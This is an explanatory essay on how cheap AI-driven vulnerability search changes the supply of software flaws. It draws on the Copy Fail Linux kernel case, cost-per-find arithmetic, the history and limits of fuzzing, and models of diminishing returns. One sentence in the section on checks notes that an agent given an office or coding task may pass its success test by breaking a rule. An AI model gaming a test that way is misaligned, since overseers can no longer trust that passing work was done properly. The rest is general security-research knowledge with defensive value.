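# What happens to system weaknesses when searching for exploits becomes nearly free

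## What does it mean for the search for flaws to become nearly free?

Large computer programs contain errors that their makers have not noticed, and some let outsiders do what the makers meant to prevent. Searching for these errors means trying things and checking the results, and most attempts find nothing. For decades this work required skilled people, who are few and expensive, and many flaws went unnoticed for years. Anthropic, a company that builds and sells AI models, attributes this to the scarcity of experts, and reports that recent models have sharply cut the cost, effort and expertise a search requires. The security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron made much the same observation in October 2025 in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, and expected both criminals and defenders to benefit.

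A weakness is any property of a system that lets someone get a result its designers did not intend. Examples include programming errors, gaps in rules, overly broad permissions and tests that accept wrong answers. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use to cause harm. Some official definitions are broader. The US standards agency NIST also counts faults in procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps software makers handle reports of flaws. Its *Vulnerability* lists configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, along with defects in code.

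### One flaw, from 2017 to 2026

Most internet servers run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2017, its developers introduced an error while optimising some of its encryption code. The error, now called Copy Fail, let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Nobody reported the flaw for nine years, until Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with an AI tool that analyses source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

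A discovery like this comes from attempts, each of which is one try at finding or using a weakness, such as a single test input or one run of an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal). Two parties can also find the same vulnerability independently, which researchers call rediscovery. It matters because a defender gains most from fixing a flaw when an attacker would otherwise have found it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measured rediscovery in bug reports for the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and found it less likely in stable releases than in development versions.

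Lee reported Copy Fail to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the stages that follow a report, in order, as validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In practice, stages can swap places or recur. CERT/CC gives the example of several recipients who each have to validate the same report. Deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and what to fix first is called triage.

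A flaw also needs an agreed name. The finder or the vendor asks for a number from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the common international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, or from a body MITRE has authorised. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that the number stays reserved until somebody supplies the affected products, the type of flaw, its cause and the state of any fix. The published entry is called a CVE. Copy Fail got its number on 22 April. A fix had reached the main Linux code three weeks earlier, on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026).

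Theori publicly disclosed the flaw on 29 April, and within a day a working exploit, meaning a way to use the vulnerability, was on the open internet. Theori published its own exploit so that defenders could test their systems. Reports of attacks were circulating by 30 April, and on 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws under attack (SC Media, *Copy Fail bug added to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities*). Most vulnerabilities never have a public exploit. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites earlier work by Householder and colleagues on 75,807 CVEs, of which 3,164, about 4%, had public exploit code.

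The last stage is installation. People install Linux in packaged versions called distributions, whose maintainers have to adopt each fix from the main code. Maintainers complained that they had received no advance notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited Copy Fail Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover*, and some distributions had nothing ready on the day of disclosure. Their users were still waiting for a fix that had existed since 1 April.

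A zero-day, in the standard sense, is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, and Infosecurity Magazine called Copy Fail one. A narrower definition is more useful for judging whether attackers got ahead of the repair. Under that definition, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. Copy Fail does not fit it, going by the date of the fix in the main code. By the time anyone reported attacks, Copy Fail was an N-day, which is a vulnerability that has already been disclosed, often with a fix that many users have not installed.

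Copy Fail has an unusually complete set of dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks and could date the disclosure for 98% of them, but found dated evidence of a fix for only 15.7%. They could not establish when the vendor first heard of the problem for any of them. Public records also don't show when a flaw entered the code or when each organisation installed the fix. Attack dates can be wrong too. One data collector had logged the publication of exploits as their use, and this error produced 40% of the attack dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement. Claims about how fast attackers move often rest on data with these kinds of gaps and errors.

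### The price of an attempt and the price of a find

"Nearly free" can describe the price of an attempt or of a confirmed find, and the two can differ widely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's researchers sent an AI agent a thousand times through the code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they write that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The thousand runs cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding probably cost some hundreds of dollars, not counting anyone's working time.

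The general relation is short:

cost per find = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking its result) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a searcher needs a hundred attempts on average for each find, and pays for both the attempt and the check each time. The formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, which may well be false in a long search of one program. The average cost of a find can also be calculated after the search. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) divides total spending on the model by the number of valid exploits and gets $0.050 per exploit for JavaScript packages. That is less than the average of $0.089 spent per package, because one package could yield several exploits.

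The following numbers are invented, to show what checking does to the sum.

| Kind of search | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Cost per find, free checking | Cost per find, $50 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive attempts | $100 | 1% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Cheap attempts | $1 | 1% | $100 | $5,100 |
| Better-aimed attempts | $10 | 5% | $200 | $1,200 |

Suppose an attempt costs $100 and one attempt in a hundred finds a real flaw. If checking the results is free, a hundredfold fall in the price of an attempt cuts the cost of each find from $10,000 to $100. If a person must spend $50 worth of time checking every result, the same fall only cuts the cost of each find from $15,000 to $5,100, and it would still be $5,000 if attempts were free. If a machine sorts the results first and flags five in every hundred for a person to check, including the real one, the cost of human checking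 drops from $5,000 to $250 per find.

Much therefore depends on having an oracle, the researchers' term for an automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded. Memory-safety flaws, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch, nearly have one built in, since they often crash the program and standard tools catch many of the rest. Carlini and colleagues mention 112 reports of such flaws that Anthropic sent to the makers of Firefox, all of them genuine. Capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles with a planted flaw and a hidden string, have a built-in check because whoever produces the string has solved the puzzle.

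Logic flaws are harder. A logic flaw is an error in what a program permits, visible only to someone who knows what it was meant to permit. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, describe one in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Ordinary users could create access tokens, which work rather like passwords, and were supposed to create them for their own accounts only. The program checked the permissions of the person asking and ignored whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token. Nothing crashed, and the program's reply looked the same as for a legitimate request. To recognise such violations automatically, Yang and colleagues had to build a separate check for each of 132 flaws, with human reviewers comparing every specification against the original advisory, the fix and the code. (The line between the two kinds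 can blur. Infosecurity Magazine and UCLA both class Copy Fail as a logic flaw, although what it gives an attacker is the power to alter memory.)

Checks also govern work unrelated to security. A workflow task is ordinary office, coding or customer-service work given to an agent, with rules to follow and a test of success. An agent that passes the test by breaking a rule has found a weakness, even if nobody asked it to look for one.

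### More attempts, or better-aimed ones

The cost of finding a flaw falls when each attempt costs less, or when attempts are better aimed and a larger share succeed. Fuzzing relies mostly on the number of attempts. It means feeding a program many generated inputs, often hundreds a second, and watching for crashes or other failures.

Running many quick random tests can be faster than choosing each test carefully. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) divides a program's possible inputs into regions, where either every input in a region reveals the same error or none reveals any. It compares a random tester, which often revisits regions, with an idealised systematic tester, which samples each region exactly once but needs time to analyse the program first. The random tester is expected to be first to sample regions that together hold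 a share *x* of all inputs if each systematic test takes more than 1 ÷ (*e* · *x* · (1 − *x*)) times as long as a random one, where *e* is about 2.718. For a share of 90%, that ratio is about four, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than about 41 milliseconds to keep up. At 99%, the ratio rises to about 37, because more and more of the random tester's draws fall in regions it has already sampled.

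Their comparison assumes that a machine can check every result in the same few milliseconds. When checking costs real money, better-aimed attempts are worth more, because a higher chance of success reduces both the number of attempts to buy and the number of results to check. In the invented figures above, each find costs twice as much with $10 attempts as with $1 attempts when checking is free, but only about a quarter as much when each check costs $50.

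Aiming a search also changes which flaws it can reach. Böhme and Paul mention code that runs only if a variable equals 780234. If the variable can hold any 32-bit number, a random tester will hit the right value about once in four billion tries, but a reader of the code can supply it at once. Carlini and colleagues aimed more coarsely, having the model score every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then starting their agents on the highest-scoring files.

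The agent built around a model can greatly change the cost of triggering a flaw. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested agents on ten tasks, each involving a real program with a flaw, and included failed runs in the cost. With the same underlying model, the agent OpenCode triggered a crash in all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, while Cybench did so in five for $49.34, or $0.86 per success against $9.87. Most of the gap came from the cost per attempt, which was nearly six times higher for Cybench, and the rest from its halved success rate. Each agent ran each task only once, so the exact ratio may not hold up. One add-on that uses feedback from test runs to guide the agent had mixed results. It raised the number of tasks OpenAI's Codex agent completed from eight to ten and lowered its bill, but with EnIGMA, the bill rose and successes fell from five to three.

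Cheaper attempts leave several questions open. Which kinds of flaw will surface first, given that machines can check some far more easily than others? Will the chance of success fall as searchers use up the easy finds, or will better targeting and new code keep it up? Which systems will no longer be safe if they were protected mainly because attacking them cost more than it could earn? Will defenders or attackers gain more from a search that both can afford? The formula also covers only the work up to a confirmed find, and triage, repair and installation still take people's time. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found.

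## What did fuzzing find, and what did it miss?

Fuzzing made attempts to break software almost effortless long before AI agents existed, so its history is the best evidence of what people find and miss when searching takes so little effort. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced it in 1988 in a list of projects for a graduate class. The idea came from a storm in which rain added stray characters to the phone line that one of the researchers was using to work from home, and those characters kept crashing ordinary programs.

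Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) turned the accident into an experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program that produced random characters, up to 100,000 at a time, and fed them to 88 utilities (the small standard programs that come with an operating system) on seven versions of Unix. On the six versions they tested widely, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. On IBM's version, 12 of the 49 utilities they tried failed, even though that version had gone through commercial product testing.

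Miller's group counted a program as failing only if it crashed or hung, a rule it kept in later studies. Under this rule, set out in UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program may respond senselessly or quietly exit and still pass. A script could therefore run the tests without anyone judging the results, but it missed any error that didn't cause a crash or hang. Whether an error caused a crash sometimes depended on the machine. A program that followed an empty pointer, a reference to no valid address, crashed at once on a Sun workstation, while on a VAX computer it carried on with whatever data it found at address zero.

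Running past the end of an array was among the most common mistakes. Some programs also used an input routine with no limit on how much it reads. The Internet worm of 1988 had exploited the same practice as one of its ways into Unix machines.

Such mistakes persisted after the method and the bugs were published. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that every system they could compare was more reliable than in 1990, but failure rates were still significant. Miller and Cooksey (2006) report that in a 2000 test, random mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45% of the Windows programs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran the original tools and a modern fuzzer, AFL++, on current versions of ten Linux utilities and found 19 distinct failures. One crash came from treating certain characters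 as negative numbers, a mistake the 1990 study had already described. The original tools also exposed crashes that AFL++ missed, partly because AFL++ could not operate one of the programs in the researchers' setup.

### How random search became efficient

A program that expects a particular format rejects most random characters at the first check, so they rarely get far into it. One remedy is to describe the format to the fuzzer. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland did this in a project called PROTOS, which tested software that handles network protocols. They generated messages that mostly followed a protocol's rules but broke them in chosen places. In 2002 their tests for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, exposed vulnerabilities in many vendors' products. But somebody has to write a new description for every protocol.

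Microsoft's SAGE analyzes a program to choose test inputs. As the program handles one input, SAGE records every condition that the input meets. It then changes one of the conditions and uses a mathematical solver to find an input that meets the new set. Such a tool can solve a single equation to reach the code in Böhme and Paul's example, which runs only when a variable equals 780234. Microsoft credits SAGE with saving millions of dollars during the development of Windows 7. But the analysis takes time, and a large program has far more paths than a solver can work through.

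American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, kept the speed of random testing and added a little feedback. The user compiles the program with small markers that record which parts of the code run. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes the loop that AFL and similar tools follow. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool, changes it at random and runs the program. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input as a bug report. If the input made the program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool to build on later. It discards all other inputs.

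Some arithmetic shows why this helps so much. Suppose a file must begin with four particular bytes, and the program checks them one at a time. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. With coverage feedback, a correct first byte pays off immediately, because the program moves on to the second check and runs new code. Suppose the fuzzer always works from its best input so far and sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value. It then needs about 1,024 tries for each correct byte, and about 4,100 for all four. The advantage vanishes if the program compares the four bytes in a single step, since a partial match then runs no new code. (AFL++, a successor to AFL, can trace the values that a program compares, which gets around many such cases.)

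The other improvement was to the oracle. A program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer, the memory set aside for some data, usually keeps running normally. Memory checkers, which programmers call sanitizers, add tests to the program during compilation and stop it as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Other checkers catch a program using memory before it has stored anything there, or doing arithmetic whose result the programming language leaves undefined. Coverage feedback and memory checkers both raised the share of attempts that succeed, and checking remained fully automatic.

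Heartbleed shows how much depended on whether anyone used these tools. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites. A sender could claim that a short message was much longer than it was. The server did not check the claim and replied with whatever lay next to the message in its memory, which could include the site's private keys. The 1990 study had recommended that programmers check the bounds of every array, and Heartbleed came from a missing check of that kind. The flaw stayed in OpenSSL for two years before a Google researcher and engineers at Codenomicon, a company that grew out of the Oulu group, found it independently in 2014. A year later, the journalist Hanno Böck showed that AFL could have found it too.

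### What fuzzing found at scale

After building a system to fuzz its Chrome browser, Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, a service that tests important open-source software for free. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. Five months at that rate comes to about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug, though the true number is probably lower because the service took time to reach that rate. With so few bugs per input, fuzzing is practical only when trying each input and checking the result take very little computation.

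By 2020, Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest totals for OSS-Fuzz, which are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. In September 2025 the service was fuzzing 1,311 projects.

Others had already fuzzed and audited some of this software for years. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes two such programs, both widely used for image processing, in which Böck thought the easy-to-find flaws were gone. OSS-Fuzz found security problems within hours of each program's enrolment, and eventually found more than 425 across the two. Earlier searchers had evidently stopped while many flaws remained.

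Most bugs that fuzzers find do not let an attacker take over a machine. Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020.

| What the bug mainly threatens | Examples | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: the program stops or slows down | running too long, running out of memory, following an empty pointer | 52% |
| Varies: the program does something unintended | numbers too large for their variable, failed internal checks, division by zero | 23% |
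| Secrecy of what is in memory | reading past the end of a buffer, as in Heartbleed | 14% |
| Integrity of what is in memory | writing past the end of a buffer | 2% |

The remaining tenth fall outside these groups. The 2% that write past the end of a buffer still came to 438 bugs, and a bug of this kind can let an attacker run their own code. Ding and Le Goues could match only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE, so anyone who counts CVEs to measure the supply of flaws will miss nearly everything that fuzzing has found.

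The programming language also affects what kinds of bugs there are to find. In Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors, Shirai and colleagues found many bugs but classed fewer than 10% of them as vulnerabilities.

Ding and Le Goues found a median time from introduction to detection of 5 days. A later study by Keller and colleagues of 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports found a median lifespan of 324 days. The results probably differ because the studies date a bug's introduction differently. Ding and Le Goues relied on Google's automatic search through earlier versions for the change that introduced each bug, and that search may miss the years a bug spent in the code before its project joined OSS-Fuzz. Both figures can be right if fuzzing catches new bugs within days but also finds old ones. The median time to detection also varied by type of bug, from about 2 days for memory leaks to 32 days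 for inputs that make a program run too long.

Fuzzing tends to find old bugs first. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 projects and about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the figure had fallen below 5%, and it then stayed around a median of 2.19% for thousands of sessions.

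New code helps explain why fuzzing keeps finding bugs. Zhu and colleagues traced about 77% of some 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent changes. The 2025 study supports this explanation. The share of code that the fuzzer reached had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28%, but it had not changed in most sessions that found none. Shirai and colleagues think the falls reflect large additions of code that the existing tests did not reach.

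### What survived

A fuzzer can test only the code its inputs reach. Somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software, and large parts of many projects have none. In *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a GitHub security researcher describes finding 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active harnesses, which reached about 19% of the code. OpenSSL, by comparison, now has 139 harnesses. The researcher writes that developers who are not security experts may assume a project is safe because it is enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, but in some enrolled projects the fuzzers had stopped running because the software no longer compiled.

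Other projects may be like GStreamer. When Shirai and colleagues chose projects for their 2026 study, only 563 of the 1,311 in OSS-Fuzz had at least ten resolved bug reports. Some of the others had only just joined, but the researchers think it unlikely that long fuzzing would find almost nothing in a working setup. They suspect faulty configurations or harnesses that reach only shallow code. Writing better harnesses takes human time, although AI systems have begun to do some of the work.

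Fuzzing also missed bugs in code that nobody had thought to fuzz. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 harnesses that reached about 60% of its code. A document viewer built on Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for a scanning format that few people have used since the 2000s. OSS-Fuzz did not test DjVuLibre, although millions of computers had it installed by default. GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in it, and a colleague showed that opening one malicious file was enough to compromise the machine. Testers of Exiv2, which handles the hidden data in photographs, had neglected the code that writes files and concentrated on the code that reads them, because attackers usually send files for others to open.

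Some flaws need inputs that random search is unlikely to find, even when a harness reaches the right code. The same researcher gives a made-up example in which a program divides by zero only if one field is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran that line 1,910 times without triggering the error, so a report of full coverage would have been accurate but misleading. Fuzzers also limit input size and running time. One flaw in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but AFL stops at about 1 megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically allow each run between 1 and 10 milliseconds. These limits keep the computing needed for each attempt low, so raising them far enough to catch such flaws would remove fuzzing's main advantage.

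A fuzzer can send the input that triggers a logic flaw like the one in Graylog and still report nothing. Fuzzers do catch logic errors when a programmer has added an internal check for the intended behavior, and failed checks of this kind make up part of the 23% in the table above. Few programmers write such checks for rules about who may do what. For most of the nine years that Copy Fail went unreported, a service called syzbot was continuously fuzzing the Linux kernel and reporting thousands of bugs.

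The Cyber Grand Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2016, showed how far machines could get without human understanding. Seven finalists entered fully automatic systems that had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them and repair their own copies. DARPA had written the programs for a simplified operating system to make analysis easier. Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) report in *Rise of the HaCRS* that the machines produced working exploits for 20 of the 80-odd programs. Some of the systems then competed against human teams, but struggled when they had to understand a program's purpose to reach the vulnerable state.

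That group then tested how much human understanding would help. Its contest system, working alone, found 36 bugs in a set of 85 programs. The group then had the system send some of the programs to people without hacking skills, many of them hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, who tried to get the programs to do new things. The system used what these people typed as starting points for its fuzzer, and the total rose to 56 bugs. The helpers could contribute without recognizing a vulnerability, by working out, say, how to play a text-based game, which random changes to an input seldom achieve.

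### What carries over to searchers that read code

A searcher that can read code can do much of what those helpers did. It can also work out that a field must equal 4,312, or that triggering a flaw takes a 2-gigabyte file, without trying every possibility. Many flaws that weren't especially subtle survived fuzzing because of how fuzzers choose inputs, so the surviving flaws are a poor guide to what will stay hidden from AI agents.

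In a small test for the 2026 study from Miller's group, Shafique and colleagues had AI agents write their own versions of the ten Linux utilities and then audit them before any fuzzing. The auditing agents searched the source code for suspicious operations, worked out how to reach them and built inputs that would do so. One agent noticed that a file-transfer program sent a server's replies straight to the user's screen, so a malicious server could have sent commands to the user's terminal. Neither the 1990 tools nor AFL++ would have reported this flaw, because it doesn't cause a crash.

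Reading the code also missed bugs. In another program, the agents fixed one leak of system resources, found the same mistake in three more places in the next round, and found the last instance two rounds after that. When the group finally fuzzed the audited programs, they found five more failures, compared with 19 in the human-written versions. The agents were working on small, well-documented programs, and a large old codebase may well be harder. Still, the result suggests that reading and random testing miss different bugs, and that a defender would want both.

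The early burst of finds is more likely to carry over to agents. A more thorough search found new flaws within hours in image software that others had fuzzed for years, and the first fuzzing session found a bug in over a third of OSS-Fuzz projects. Agents that can find kinds of flaw that fuzzers could not should meet a similar backlog, probably in well-tested software too. Fuzzing's backlog came mostly from crashes and memory errors, so it may not show how long the agents' backlog will last.

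Getting bugs fixed may be the hardest part of fuzzing's record to repeat. Half of the OSS-Fuzz bugs that developers fixed took 5.3 days or less, and each report normally came with an input that made the program fail on demand. Developers left 86% of bugs unfixed when the failure did not recur reliably, compared with 12% of the rest. Some of those unreliable reports probably described no real fault, but that is also hard to establish without a working example. A maintainer is in much the same position when an agent reports a logic flaw from reading code alone, because the problem sounds plausible but there is no quick way to confirm it.

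## Does more searching use up the flaws or keep turning up new ones?

Nobody can find a flaw again once it has been fixed, so enough searching might eventually use up a program's flaws. The projects in OSS-Fuzz have not run out, but developers kept changing them while the fuzzers ran. To find out whether searching uses up flaws, it helps to start with a program that stays the same while the search gets more intense.

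### Why the next bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs with two fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, using over four years of processor time. They measured effort in number of machines, but instead of running thousands of them, they recorded when each find happened and rescaled the time, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so it overstates how well large fleets perform. In a small side experiment, 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs did little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage feedback.

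Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would expose in under a minute what one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each extra bug multiplies the number needed. If the first extra bug takes two machines and the second takes four, the tenth takes 1,024. When Böhme and Falk plotted extra vulnerabilities and crashes against the number of doublings, a straight line explained over 97% of the variation.

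They explain this by comparing a fuzzer to someone collecting species. A biologist catches the common insects on the first day and may wait years for the rarest. In the same way, each bug turns up in some fraction *p* of a fuzzer's random inputs. The chance of having found it after *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and adding up these chances for all the bugs gives the expected number found:

S(*n*) = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

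A bug triggered by one input in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 inputs and is almost certain to appear in the first 10 million. Extra machines are therefore good value for any single bug, because doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding it until that chance is high.

Each new bug takes more searching to find because bugs differ so much in rarity. Suppose a program has roughly equal numbers of bugs triggered by one in a million inputs, one in two million, one in four million, and so on. A searcher who has tried a few million inputs has found most of the first group and must double the number of inputs to find the same share of the next group. Every doubling then brings roughly the same number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with rarities spread in this way and got a line much like the one they had measured. If all the bugs were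 about equally rare, a modest increase in machines would expose most of them at once.

Böhme and Falk give the example of an attacker who uses the same fuzzer as Google. Google has stopped finding bugs after a month on 25,000 machines, so it runs the fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. The attacker would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding even one.

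The 15% figure looks too low under the paper's own law. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five more bugs, each doubling finds about 0.75. The attacker's inputs are fresh random draws, so an attacker with 5 million machines would bring the total number of inputs to three times what Google tried, which should expose about one more bug on average. A defender who searches first with many machines leaves much less for others to find, but an attacker with similar resources could still find something.

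Some programs were harder to search than the law predicts. On Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. But on libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through, and a three-month run had two distinct phases of steady growth. A fuzzer may have to get past one difficult check before it can reach a new region of a program, so a long stretch without finds does not prove that nothing is left.

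The law also holds only if the searcher stays the same. Practitioners who responded to the work thought better fuzzers would help more than extra machines. In the model, a better tool raises *p* for many bugs at once.

### When a search runs dry

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a simple formula to compare searchers that differ in speed and creativity:

R = C · t^(−α)

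R is the number of new vulnerabilities found per week, t is the number of weeks of searching so far, and C is the rate at the end of the first week. The exponent α measures how quickly the rate falls. Adding up the finds between week T₁ and week T₂ gives the total:

S = C ÷ (1 − α) × (T₂^(1 − α) − T₁^(1 − α))

They took α from earlier experiments, which put it between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzing and around 0.4 for a bug-bounty crowd, people who report flaws in the hope of payment. To estimate C for fuzzing, they used an 18-day test of the video software FFmpeg that produced 400 distinct crashes. Across all the software in that experiment, 363 separate bugs caused about 4,000 crashes. The same ratio gives about 36 bugs for FFmpeg, which corresponds to a C of 85.5 if α is 3. Some of those bugs probably have no security impact, so the estimate probably overstates how many vulnerabilities fuzzing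 finds. For the crowd, they assumed ten vulnerabilities in a typical first week, which makes C about 6.

From the end of week 1 to the end of the first year, the fuzzer finds 85.5 ÷ 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ 52²), or about 43 flaws. It finds about 32 of these in the second week, and almost no more after the first year. Excluding its first ten flaws, the crowd finds 10 × (52^0.6 − 1), or about 97, in the first year and about 416 in ten years.

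Lohn and Jackson also imagine two AI searchers, one that works ten times as fast as the crowd and one with an α ten times smaller. The table applies their formula to all four, taking "ten times as fast" to mean ten times as many attempts a week.

| Searcher | C | α | Flaws found in one year | Flaws found in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzing | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Bug-bounty crowd | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
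| Ten times as fast as the crowd | about 24 | 0.4 | 386 | about 1,660 |
| More creative than the crowd | 6 | 0.04 | 271 | about 2,520 |

The total number of finds has a ceiling only if α is above 1. The weekly rate falls in every case, but each doubling of the search time adds twice as many weeks as the one before. When α is 0.4, the extra weeks more than make up for the lower rate, so each doubling brings about 1.5 times as many finds as the one before, and the total grows without limit. When α is 3, each doubling brings only a quarter as many, and the total stays below C ÷ (α − 1), which is just under 43.

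When α is exactly 1, every doubling brings the same number of finds, as in Böhme and Falk's law. The two papers therefore differ somewhat on fuzzing. In Lohn and Jackson's model, it stops finding bugs within months, while under Böhme and Falk's law each new find may just take more and more computing, although they allow for worse results. Either way, a fuzzer that has stopped finding bugs soon becomes a poor use of extra machines.

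Finds grow more slowly than attempts. At an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts produce only about four times as many finds. At an α of 3, extra speed mostly finds the same flaws sooner. The more creative searcher starts behind the faster one but overtakes its total after about three years. AI agents that only make attempts cheaper will therefore meet the same diminishing returns as larger fuzzing fleets, but agents that also lower α could keep finding flaws for much longer.

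Lohn and Jackson do not think a lower α is always good for defenders. A creative searcher may keep finding flaws for years, and each one needs a fix and might be exploited. To leave attackers few flaws when a program is released, they prefer a fast search beforehand. This works best if attackers lack the more creative tool, since a fast search for easy flaws does little to stop someone who can find the hard ones.

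No program has infinitely many flaws, so any search with α below 1 must eventually slow down more than the formula predicts. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge this, but see no sign that human searchers are close to the limit. The formula also has no term for developers adding code, or for fixes that introduce new flaws or remove several related ones together. It treats effort as constant, but new people join a bounty crowd and may look in places that others ignored. The crowd's low α could therefore reflect these arrivals as much as a steady supply of flaws.

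In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is in practice unlimited. His main support is Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory that rules out any general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behavior. No tool can therefore list all the vulnerabilities in every program. But the theorem does not show that any particular program has endless flaws. People have proved some programs correct in specific respects, and Spring accepts that specialized tools can do this.

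He argues more persuasively that whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on the rules the system is supposed to follow, which differ between organizations and change over time. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working as intended if it is a public service, but has a vulnerability if it is meant only for one company's staff. A system can therefore gain vulnerabilities even if nobody changes its code.

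### What happened in real software

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all the work of finding and publishing flaws made anyone safer. When a company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users take months to install the fix. If the finder had kept quiet, an attacker might never have discovered the flaw. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after publication, C_priv the extra cost if attackers use the flaw secretly beforehand, and *p* the chance that an attacker finds it independently. Publishing lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

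*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would add half as much damage as the public ones, for example, *p* must be over two thirds. Rescorla also pointed out that *p* depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has a huge number and people find them in random order, two searchers will seldom find the same one. Removing one flaw then does little to hinder an attacker, who can find another.

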